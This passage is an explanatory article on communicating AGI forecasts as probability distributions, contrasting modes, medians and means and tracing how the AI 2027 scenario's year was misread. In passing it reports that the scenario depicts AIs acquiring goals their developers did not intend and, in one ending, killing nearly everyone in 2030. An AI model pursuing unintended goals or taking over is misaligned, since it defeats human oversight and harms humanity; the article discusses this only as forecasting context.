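# Communicating AGI forecasts as probability distributions instead of single dates

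## What an AGI forecast contains and what a single year leaves out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as people across nearly all cognitive work. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but heads of AI companies, academics answering surveys, users of prediction sites such as Metaculus, and a few specialist research groups try to forecast it. In the field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Governments, companies and students choosing a career have reasons to want one.

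Many AGI forecasters spread probability across decades, giving some years more than others, and may assign some to AGI never arriving. The public mostly hears a single year. There are several defensible ways to choose that year from a forecaster's distribution, and their results can differ by more than a decade.

### The milestone comes before the date

A forecast date means little unless the forecaster says what is predicted to arrive then. For that reason, the AI Futures Project has mostly stopped using "AGI" in its forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses the word only for a loose group of milestones, and gives each milestone its own definition and dates. Three of these milestones are relevant here.

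The earliest milestone is the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. More exactly, if the AI were placed in a present-day company with no human coders and given 5% of the company's computing power, it would have to keep the work moving as fast as the human coders would have without any AI.

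A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also choose which experiments to run and learn from the results, a skill the group calls research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the SAR milestone at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

The group uses Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as its stand-in for AGI. The test is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

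One forecaster can expect these milestones years apart. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, gave even odds of AC by late 2029 and of TED-AI by December 2030. His colleague Eli Lifland gave even odds of AC by early 2032 and of TED-AI by January 2035. Which of two people has the "shorter timeline" can also depend on the milestone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected AC sooner than Lifland did but TED-AI later.

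Small changes in how AGI is described can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites two results from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. For the full automation of all human occupations, which sounds nearly the same, they gave even odds by 2116, 69 years later.

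If a forecaster leaves the milestone vague, someone else has to define it precisely before anyone can score the forecast. The AI company Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a precise test for that phrase before it could estimate the prediction's probability, which it put at about 6%.

A forecast can also include conditions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Previously, the group's documentation implied that its members were allowing for such slowdowns, but some of them were explicitly assuming there would be none.

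It also matters whether a number comes from a model or a person. The group calls a forecaster's own final view, after adjusting a model's output, an "all-things-considered forecast." Brendan Halstead's version of the group's model gave a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought that was too confident and published 60% and 80% instead.

### Two drawings of one distribution

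Once the milestone is fixed, the forecast is a distribution that assigns probability to every possible arrival date and to "never". Forecasters usually draw it in one of two ways.

A density curve has time on the horizontal axis. Its height at a date shows how concentrated the probability is around that date, and the area under it between two dates is the chance that the milestone arrives between them. A cumulative curve shows, for each date, the chance that the milestone has already arrived. It starts near zero and never falls. If the forecaster gives "never" a 10% chance, the cumulative curve levels off at 90%. Both curves contain the same information, since the cumulative curve at any date equals the area under the density curve up to that date.

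A reader can use a cumulative curve to find the probability of an event by a given date, or the date by which the event reaches a given probability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarised Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report both ways. The report estimated how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain. Its forecast was for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. The report gave an 8% chance of this by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability reached 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 90% some time after 2100.

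The 2023 survey found large differences between researchers who gave probabilities for fixed years and researchers who gave years for fixed probabilities, although in principle the two formats should produce the same answers. Presumably many of the researchers had no settled probability distribution in mind and made one up when asked.

Four summaries of a distribution are common. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability. The 80% interval runs from the date with 10% cumulative probability to the date with 90%, so the actual date will fall outside even a well-calibrated interval one time in five.

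If a forecaster gives "never" any probability, the mean has no finite value, because "never" counts as an infinitely distant year. The median is still finite as long as "never" gets less than half the probability. Some surveys deal with this by splitting the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a standing panel whose members gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and then gave the year, assuming that this happens. The experts' median year was 2050.

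A median year that assumes AGI will arrive can be mistaken for the forecaster's overall median. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive before then, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so their overall median is later than 2050.

### Why the years come apart

The distribution of possible AGI arrival dates skews right. It is cut off at the present, because a milestone that nobody has reached cannot have an arrival date in the past, but it has a long right tail because the date can lie many decades ahead. The mode, median and mean therefore fall on different dates, unlike in a symmetric bell curve, so it matters which one a forecaster gives.

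A second reason is that errors about the pace of progress are multiplicative. A milestone that is ten years away at the expected pace would come five years early if progress were twice as fast, but ten years late if it were half as fast.

At the end of 2025, Lifland's all-things-considered forecast for AC gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The distribution is lopsided, with five years between his 10% date and his median, and more than fifty between his median and his 90% date.

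A standard curve with this shape is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Two numbers fix it: the median wait *m*, and the log standard deviation *σ*, which sets the width. Take a forecaster who, at the start of 2026, has *m* = 5 years and *σ* = 1. One standard deviation then means multiplying or dividing the wait by *e*, about 2.72. So there are roughly two chances in three that the wait is between 1.8 and 13.6 years. The summaries follow from short formulas:

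- mode = *m* × e^(−σ²) = 5 ÷ 2.72 = 1.8 years
- mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2) = 5 × 1.65 = 8.2 years
- 80% interval = from *m* ÷ e^(1.28σ) to *m* × e^(1.28σ) = 1.4 to 18 years

| Summary | Wait from January 2026 | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 80% interval | 1.4 years | May 2027 | 10% |
| Mode | 1.8 years | November 2027 | 16% |
| Median | 5 years | January 2031 | 50% |
| Mean | 8.2 years | March 2034 | 69% |
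| End of 80% interval | 18 years | January 2044 | 90% |

Four people who hold exactly this view could still give different answers when asked when AGI will arrive. One gives the most likely year, 2027. Another gives the even-odds date, 2031. A third gives the average, 2034. The fourth is cautious and gives 2044, a date by which AGI will almost surely be here. All four are honest and agree completely, but a journalist who collected their answers could fairly write that experts differ by 17 years.

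The mode is the strangest of these to hear as a prediction, because the person giving it thinks there is an 84% chance that AGI will *not* have arrived by then. It is also fragile, since in this example 2027 holds 12.6% of the probability and 2028 holds 12.5%, so a trivial change of mind would move it by a year. Yet the best-known year in the field is a mode. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was named after the year its writers then thought most likely, and their medians were later.

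The median is more robust, but it isn't a date on which to expect AGI either. In this distribution, the chance that AGI arrives within a year of the median, before or after, is about 16%.

### Kokotajlo's forecast of January 2026

Real forecasts have the same general shape. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes the distribution for TED-AI that Kokotajlo published in January 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord analyzes it in *Broad Timelines*, a Forethought essay arguing that people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. By Ord's reading, the density peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance that TED-AI arrives by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

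The median is almost the same as in the lognormal example, but Kokotajlo's curve has more probability at both extremes. He thought there was about a 10% chance that TED-AI would come within roughly a year, and about a 10% chance that it was more than 25 years off. The lognormal gives each about 5%. Quoting "2030" alone would hide both extremes, and "2028" would be worse, since he gave a 73% chance that TED-AI would take longer.

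Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term. The term that ends in January 2029 gets 28%, the next one 35%, the one after that 13%, and all later terms together 24%. Kokotajlo's most likely year, 2028, therefore falls in the current term, while his most likely term is the next one. The two differ because the most likely period depends on how finely the calendar is divided. The next term covers four full years, whereas the current one had only three left when he published.

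Kokotajlo has since revised that distribution. By April 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved its TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote that SAR would likely arrive during 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Repeating "Kokotajlo's median is 2030" without the month he said it presents an outdated forecast as his current one.

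### What a wide spread can mean

Kokotajlo's interval of more than two decades describes one person's uncertainty. Ord's interval is wider. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. One person's uncertainty should shrink as evidence comes in, though the evidence that settles it may come very late.

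A chart can look just as wide because several people disagree. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each gave a distribution for the year in which AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves were skewed to the right and overlapped a good deal. Ord suggests that averaging them into one would be a reasonable choice for a reader.

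An average of several forecasters' distributions is reasonable to plan with, but it doesn't show whether its width comes from disagreement between forecasters or from each one's own uncertainty. If one forecaster is sure of 2028 to 2030 and another is sure of 2045 to 2050, their average stretches across 22 years, although neither is unsure by more than five. Metaculus's community forecast and the combined curve from the 2023 survey are pooled in this way, so readers need the individual curves to tell how unsure the contributors are. At the AI Futures Project in January 2026, disagreement contributed less than individual uncertainty, since Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI were about four years apart, a fraction of the width of Kokotajlo's own interval.

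The milestone is also vague, so two people could agree on everything AI can do in every year from now to 2040 and still name different years for AGI. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. It has a clear edge when seen from the valley, but the haze thickens gradually as hikers climb into it, and they can't agree on when they entered. He thinks it is already getting misty. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that current frontier AI should count as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher, but he accepts that this is debatable.

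A stricter definition of AGI reduces that kind of spread, but more evidence about AI does not. This is why the AI Futures Project writes tests like the one about 95% of remote jobs. People can still disagree about whether a system would pass that test, because it depends on how a future system would perform in the present-day economy, and nobody will ever be able to run it.

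## Why a scenario's year is not its authors' forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, a detailed story of one possible future. Climate researchers also use scenarios, and the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a review of climate science for governments, distinguishes them from forecasts. A forecast gives the outcome its makers consider most likely, while a scenario only has to be plausible and internally consistent. Because a scenario has no stated likelihood, readers can't infer a probability from its dates.

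People also confuse scenarios with conditional forecasts and with worst cases. A conditional forecast is what the forecaster expects if something else happens first, such as how governments would react if AGI arrived in 2027. Someone can make that forecast and still think AGI in 2027 is unlikely. A worst case is a future that planners pick because of the damage it would do. A hospital may prepare for one even if its chance is only 1%.

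AI 2027 doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they were depicting "one of many possible futures", but also that their goal was "predictive accuracy". In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained how they combined the two. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. On the big questions, such as when AGI arrives and whether it ends up with goals its developers didn't intend, they tried to write what they thought most likely. Then they filled in specifics that they knew were individually improbable. For instance, they had to give the AIs a particular goal, and Lifland recalled putting perhaps 10% or 20% on the one they chose.

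Each added detail makes a scenario less likely to come true exactly as written. A story with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. The authors were also less confident in the later parts of their story. Their role-playing exercise begins in the scenario's April 2027 because, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, that is the last point that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, major governments would consider extreme moves.

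Many organisations avoid the confusion by publishing several scenarios at once, which makes it obvious that at most one can come true. CFG, a European think tank, contrasts sets of scenarios, such as Shell's on energy, with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a single story about AI that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. AI 2027 has two endings, partly because the team worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. But both endings follow the same story until well into 2027, so the reader still gets only one timetable.

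In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another scenario with a year in its title, *AI 2040*, but this one is a recommendation. In its story, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040, when it would otherwise have come in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) correctly reported it as a proposal to slow down. But a reader who saw only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could easily conclude that the group had moved its forecast by 13 years.

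### How a story made of likely steps ends too early

A writer who wants to tell the "most likely" story can find the most likely year in the overall distribution of arrival dates and write a story that ends there. Or the writer can start from today, write down whatever is most likely to happen next, and repeat until AGI arrives. The step-by-step story usually ends earlier, and it can end much earlier.

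Suppose AGI requires four stages in sequence. Each stage has a lognormal duration with a median of 9 months and a log standard deviation *σ* of 0.8, and the stages are independent, so a delay in one doesn't change how long the others are likely to take. The most likely duration of a single stage is 9 ÷ e^(*σ*²), or about 4.7 months. A writer who gives every stage its most likely duration will therefore show AGI arriving after 4 × 4.7, or about 19, months.

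To find the most likely total, one needs the distribution of the sum. There is no simple exact formula for that, but the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation replaces the sum with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance:

- mean of one stage = 9 × e^0.32 = 12.4 months, so the mean total is 49.6 months
- variance of one stage = 12.4² × (e^0.64 − 1) = 138, so the variance of the total is 551
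- *σ*² of the total = ln(1 + 551 ÷ 49.6²) = 0.202, so *σ* is 0.45
- median total = 49.6 ÷ e^0.101 = 45 months
- most likely total = 45 ÷ e^0.202 = 37 months

| How the end date is chosen | Months from start | Chance that all four stages are done |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage takes its most likely time | 19 | 2–3% |
| Every stage takes its median time | 36 | 31% |
| Most likely total | 37 | 33% |
| Median total | 45 | 50% |
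| Mean total | 50 | 59% |

*Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals* (2015) notes that the method works well in the centre of the distribution but that nobody has a practical way to tune it near zero, so the probability in the top row is rough. With a January 2026 start, the step-by-step scenario would reach AGI in summer 2027. The writer's own most likely date would be early 2029, and the median would be autumn 2029.

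Each stage of the step-by-step story is plausible on its own, with a 21% chance of finishing within its most likely time, but the chance that all four stages finish that quickly is 0.2%. Some stages will be faster than expected and others slower. A fast stage can save a few months at most, because its duration can't fall below zero, but a slow one can add years. Adding up the stages' medians also underestimates the total, though by less, giving 36 months when the median total is 45. Of the common summaries, only the means can be safely added.

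Construction planners face this problem too. *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses the example of building a house. When each task has one fixed duration, the schedule has the house finished on February 10. GAO then gives each task a shortest, a most likely and a longest duration (installing the drywall takes three, four or six days) and has a computer draw durations at random thousands of times. The expected finish moves to February 25, and the chance of finishing by February 10 is about 7%. A builder who wanted to be 70% sure of finishing on time would have to promise March 2.

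A participant in a forum debate about AI 2027 gave an everyday example of how a scenario's timeline can be shorter than a forecast. Someone may estimate that a project will take six months, but when they write it out step by step, the steps may add up to four. The other two months are for delays, some of which the person expects without knowing where they will occur. The six-month estimate is better for planning around the project, but a colleague can follow and criticise the four-month list more easily.

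Writers leave surprises out of a story in the same way. Lifland gave the example of something extraordinary that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely event will leave it out every month, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. The resulting story has too few strange events, and some of the missing ones could have sped AI up rather than slowed it down.

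The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the stages are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, so that one slow stage meant four slow stages, the total would be four times the length of one stage. Its most likely value would be 19 months, and the step-by-step story would end on the most likely date. Real AI forecasts fall between these extremes. Lifland told AXRP that he thinks the time until AI can automate coding is quite correlated with the time from there to AGI, because reaching coding automation quickly would suggest that AI needs less computing power and fewer new algorithms than people feared. So the step-by-step method probably underestimates the most likely total by less in AI forecasting than in the four-stage example, but it still underestimates it.

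Kokotajlo and colleagues say they started the AI 2027 timeline from Kokotajlo's overall median when they began drafting in early 2024. That median had moved later by publication, but they say 2027 was still at or near their most likely year. In a footnote to the original scenario, they say it depicts ["something like our mode"]. They did write the scenario one period at a time, and a critic suspected that they had only chained likely steps together. Lifland replied that he meant the single most likely year for the arrival of a superhuman coder, an earlier version of the Automated Coder milestone. If that is right, the date in AI 2027 is earlier than the authors' medians because the distribution is skewed, not because of an error in adding up the steps.

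### Which year should a scenario use?

The authors noticed before publication that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's prose, published the launch post *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. It gave two reasons for leaving the story's dates unchanged: 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and changing it would have been annoying. The second reason probably mattered a good deal, since Lifland also remembers that moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work. But it doesn't help anyone starting a new scenario choose a year, and readers have since argued about whether the most likely year was the right choice. Some would have preferred 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's.

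Defenders of using the mode, the most likely date, often argue that it makes a scenario concrete. The story can follow events roughly as the scenario's authors expect them to go, whereas their later medians allow for delays that nobody can name in advance. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* supports the use of such stories, arguing that a chronological narrative is especially useful when the future may depart sharply from gradual change, which is what the scenario's authors expect of AI.

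That is a good reason to write a scenario, but a weaker reason to set it early. A story set at the median would need some particular delay, such as a chip shortage or a failed training run. Any one delay is unlikely, but authors who could settle on a guess about an AI's goals with a 10% or 20% chance of being right could have settled on a delay too. Lifland himself suspects they should have included more surprises, though he adds that critics would have seized on each one.

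A different defence is that people need to hear about dangers that may come sooner than they think, even if the chance is below 50%. This seems right. A government that learned there was a one-in-four chance of AGI within three years would need to prepare, and it would be reckless to wait until the chance reached 50%. But the argument applies equally to a year with a 10% chance, which nobody would call a best guess, so it supports publishing an early scenario as a warning and labelling it as one. Moving the story a little later would also weaken the warning very little, since, as one critic pointed out, AGI in 2030 still sounds startlingly soon to most of the public.

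Lifland thinks it is fine to use the mode as long as the year falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecaster's distribution and the authors disclose the choice. In the four-stage example, that range runs from 28 to 71 months. The most likely total falls well inside it and the 19-month story falls outside, so the test catches the step-by-step error.

Some modes also fail the test. In a lognormal distribution, the chance that AGI arrives by the modal year depends only on *σ*. It is 21% when *σ* is 0.8, 16% when *σ* is 1, and 7% when *σ* is 1.5. The mode fails once *σ* rises above about 1.04. The modal year Kokotajlo gave in January 2026 passed the test because it was at the 27th percentile of his distribution. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. If his distribution were lognormal, *σ* would be about 1.4 and the mode would be near the 9th percentile. A forecaster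 that uncertain shouldn't name a scenario after the most likely year.

However, the test allows a wide range of years. Under Kokotajlo's January distribution, 2028, 2030 and 2037 would all pass, so the test is better at ruling out misleading years than at picking a good one. When a scenario has several authors, they also have to decide whose percentiles to use. AI 2027 used Kokotajlo's view because the team thought one person with the final say would work better than a committee. Lifland has since said that it probably would have been reasonable to push for a date between his view and Kokotajlo's.

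The condition about openness is hard to meet. AI 2027's authors disclosed in a footnote and in the launch post that their medians were later than the scenario's year. But critics mainly object that readers take a scenario's year as the forecast whatever the footnotes say, and there is some evidence that people pay less attention to explicit probabilities when a good story accompanies them. In *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers*, Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) studied people who judged forecasts containing both a narrative and a stated likelihood. The less numerate concentrated on the narrative, while the more numerate made more use of the likelihood. AI 2027's caveat was even easier to miss than those likelihoods, because the year was in the title and the caveat was in a note.

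Kokotajlo himself also made it easy to mistake 2027 for the forecast. In a New York Times column from the week of the launch, reprinted in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he said that the team predicted AIs would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". He later said that he had also told the columnist about his longer timelines and the difference between a median and a mode.

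Critics also worry that if 2027 ends without AGI, many people will decide that the authors are always wrong and miss the point of the scenario. A story set between 2028 and 2030 would have stayed relevant for longer, but such a small change would have reduced the risk only modestly. On Kokotajlo's January 2026 numbers, a story set in his modal year had a 73% chance of depicting AGI too early, and one set at his median still had a 50% chance. To get the risk down to 15%, he would have had to use his 85th percentile, which was later than 2036. A scenario set that late would be useless as a warning if AGI came early, which is when a warning matters most. It is also too soon to say that 2027 will prove too early, since the group has since put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 somewhere near even if nobody deliberately slows AI down.

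A scenario needs dates to be concrete, but its title can leave out the year. A forecaster whose distribution isn't too wide can defensibly place the story's events at the mode. One member of the team argued for a while for the title *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, which would have left every date in the story unchanged and given headline writers no year to copy.

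## How the year in AI 2027 was read, April 2025 to November 2026

When AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so neither thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027. Both medians come from a history of their forecasts that the AI Futures Project published in January 2026.

Alongside the story, the team published two variants of a timelines model, which gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder. These were closer to the title than Lifland's personal median of 2030. He thought the model might be flawed or incomplete, and other ways of estimating the date mostly gave later dates. He then added a year to get from the superhuman coder to AGI. A sceptical reader who checked the title against the supplements would therefore have found dates that seemed to confirm it, although one of the main forecasters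 didn't fully believe them.

### Where the authors stated their uncertainty

The later medians were public. Kokotajlo had announced in February 2025 that his had moved from 2027 to 2028. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander subtitled the launch post "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly an 80% chance that events would move more slowly. This was probably the team's clearest written statement about the date, and it appeared on a different website from the scenario.

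On the scenario's site, Kokotajlo and colleagues called the story their "best guess" in the opening lines and put the explanation about the mode in a footnote to that sentence. They hedged plenty elsewhere on the site, but mostly about what would happen rather than when. In their introductory material, they called their task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. In that comparison, the events are highly uncertain but the year is assumed.

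A box between the 2026 and 2027 chapters of AI 2027 explains why the later chapters are less certain. In the story, AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. That range describes how long the transition lasts, not when it begins. The box also calls the one-year transition "roughly our median guess", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that 2027 was the median date for AGI.

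The introduction to the PDF edition is more cautious. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade and warn that much of the story is guesswork, but they don't mention modes or medians there.

The scenario soon reached many people who were unlikely to read its footnotes. About a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours, and video adaptations drew millions of views. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance read it. The podcast's host introduced the scenario as a description of how the world might get "from the present to AGI by 2027". That summary is fair and includes the word "might", but 2027 is the only date it gives for AGI. Kokotajlo has since said that he didn't expect people to make such a big deal of the difference between his mode and his median.

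On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the site's introduction saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 was their most likely year at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The phrase "somewhat longer" links to an explanation of right-skewed histograms. The note was an improvement because it put the distinction between the most likely year and the median in the main text. But that sentence gives no medians, and "somewhat" describes both Kokotajlo's gap of one year and Lifland's gap of four.

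The team also considered renaming the scenario. Kokotajlo disliked the idea because it seemed to have large drawbacks as a way to draw attention to something they had been saying from the start, but he said they might have to do it anyway. He said they were also working on a second big scenario, "AI 2032", set at Lifland's median, so that 2027 would no longer be the only year they presented.

### The press and the December 2025 model

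At the end of December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will reach various milestones and how quickly it will improve after that, along with a website that displayed the resulting dates. Several news outlets treated the release as a postponement of catastrophe. The Guardian's headline, as listed by the AI Futures Project, was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) had a similar theme.

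Inc went further with the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", which misreports even the scenario. As Lifland told AXRP, the AIs in the story kill nearly everyone in 2030, and only in one of its two endings.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* was more careful. It correctly described 2027 as the "most likely year" in which AI could automate coding and take control of its own progress. It also quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines already ran past 2027 at publication and had since lengthened a bit, to "around 2030" with a lot of uncertainty.

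Further down, however, the article reported that the new model predicted autonomous coding "in the 2030s, rather than 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. It called this a delay of about three years, although 2034 is seven years after 2027. The three years presumably came from comparing the new model with the group's old one, which would be a like-for-like comparison. The article also presented Kokotajlo's "around 2030" remark as his explanation of the December revision, but the AI Futures Project dates the remark to November, before the new model came out.

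The Independent also ran a short, less careful bulletin that omitted both "most likely" and Kokotajlo's "around 2030". According to the bulletin, the project "initially predicted" that AI could develop superintelligence and autonomous coding by 2027, and the group now expected autonomous coding in the 2030s.

In late January the group published its clarification, which accused the press of three errors. It said the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors had been confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027. It said the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old mode with a figure from the new model that was not a mode, and that the Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. It also said the same four outlets had treated the default dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view,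 when those dates came from Lifland's parameters.

Confusing the two men had visible effects. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder (AC) was then late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. "The 2030s" would have been wrong for Kokotajlo's median, though only by a few months.

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame. It wrote that comparing the old mode with the new output was wrong, but tricky, since "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very ...". It defended the website, where a note in the top-left corner had identified whose parameters were in use, but changed the default to Kokotajlo's anyway. It added that people other than journalists had also struggled to follow how its authors' views had changed.

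Their complaint about overconfidence is mostly fair, though Kokotajlo's remark to the New York Times about "the end of 2027 or so" didn't help. In the comments on a forum copy of the clarification, the AI Futures Project team said they had asked for corrections by writing to each publication's contact address. Only one publication replied, and it denied that its article contained any errors. A commenter suggested writing directly to the reporters and their editors, which might have worked better.

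### What the model's default date meant

The website gave what the group calls the "arrival date with median parameters", which is neither a mode nor a median.

A model like this one has many uncertain inputs, such as how fast AI's coding ability is improving and how much ability full automation requires, and the forecaster gives each one a distribution. One way to get a date is to set every input to its median and run the model once. The other is a Monte Carlo simulation, the method GAO used in its house example, in which a computer draws the inputs at random and runs the model thousands of times. The median is then the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone.

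If only one input is uncertain, and raising it always makes the date later, the two methods agree, because half of the draws fall on each side of its median. With several uncertain inputs, they can disagree. In the previous section's four-stage example, the stages' medians added up to nine months less than the median total. Nothing goes unusually badly in a run with every input at its median, but something does in most simulated futures. Simulations in which the milestone never arrives also push the median later, and a single run with median inputs can't show them.

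The gap may explain why newspapers were reporting superintelligence for 2034, earlier than the model's date for TED-AI, a less advanced milestone that should come first. Lifland's own median for TED-AI was January 2035, which the AI Futures Project describes as a year and a half earlier than the model's output, so the model's date was about mid-2036. Lifland was probably comparing his view with the median of the simulations, while the website showed the single run with median inputs.

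Even a correct reading of the model's output wouldn't give a forecaster's opinion. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published a much smaller model that makes this easy to check. It has three inputs, and Kokotajlo's medians for them were:

- AI currently makes coding 2 times as fast.
- The extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles every 5 months.
- AC corresponds to coding 20 times as fast.

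The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months per doubling, that is about 21 months, so counting from August 2026, the model gives May 2028. Kokotajlo's median for AC in the same post was November 2027, six months earlier. The small model assumes steady exponential growth, whereas the authors expected growth to speed up somewhat, and Kokotajlo was also weighing other methods.

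### How far the forecasts had really moved

The size of the "delay" depends heavily on which figures someone compares. The table follows the group's convention of treating a forecast that names only a year as the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's new mode is Ord's reading of Kokotajlo's January distribution.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
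| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
| Superintelligence: the scenario, then the model's default display | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

Each of the first three rows compares two figures of the same kind. The last row compares Kokotajlo's mode with a single run of a model using Lifland's inputs, and it shows by far the largest change. The press was right that the forecasts had moved later, but Kokotajlo's had moved about a third as far as a comparison with 2034 would indicate.

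Over a longer period, the delay looks smaller still. The AI Futures Project reconstructed Kokotajlo's medians for AGI back to 2018:

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | 30% by 2040, on Metaculus |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | 40% by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | about 50% that a "point of no return" comes by then |
| August 2021 to early 2022 | 2029 | stated median |
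| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | stated median |
| February to April 2025 | 2028 | stated median |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | stated median |
| November 2025 | 2030 | "around 2030" |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | published distribution |

Between 2018 and the end of 2022, his median moved 43 years earlier, and between January 2025 and January 2026 it moved about three and a half years later. Someone who read only the January 2026 coverage would have learned only about the second shift.

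The early rows are rough. The 2070 and 2050 figures are the group's guesses at the median that would fit the probabilities he gave for 2040. The November 2020 figure is for a point of no return, which isn't the same as AGI and might come before it, so the apparently sudden move from 2050 to 2030 within one year may partly reflect the change of question.

Lifland's median started later and moved in the same direction. It was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in July 2022, 2038 in January 2024, 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 when AI 2027 came out. In July 2025 he moved it back to 2033, after corrections to the timelines model and a study that found AI was helping programmers less than expected. In November he moved it to 2035. He had therefore started moving his forecast to later years well before the December model that the newspapers wrote about.

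### The dates move back towards 2027

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project opened its quarterly update by reminding readers that it had promised to revise its forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) also shifted earlier by about a year and a half, Kokotajlo's to around mid-2029.

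The main reason was faster progress on coding. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete by how long they take skilled people. In January Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this length was doubling every five and a half months. By April Kokotajlo's estimate was four months and Lifland's was four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length required for AC from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

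In the August update, which introduced the explicit no-slowdown condition, Lifland and colleagues gave three points on each person's distribution for AC:

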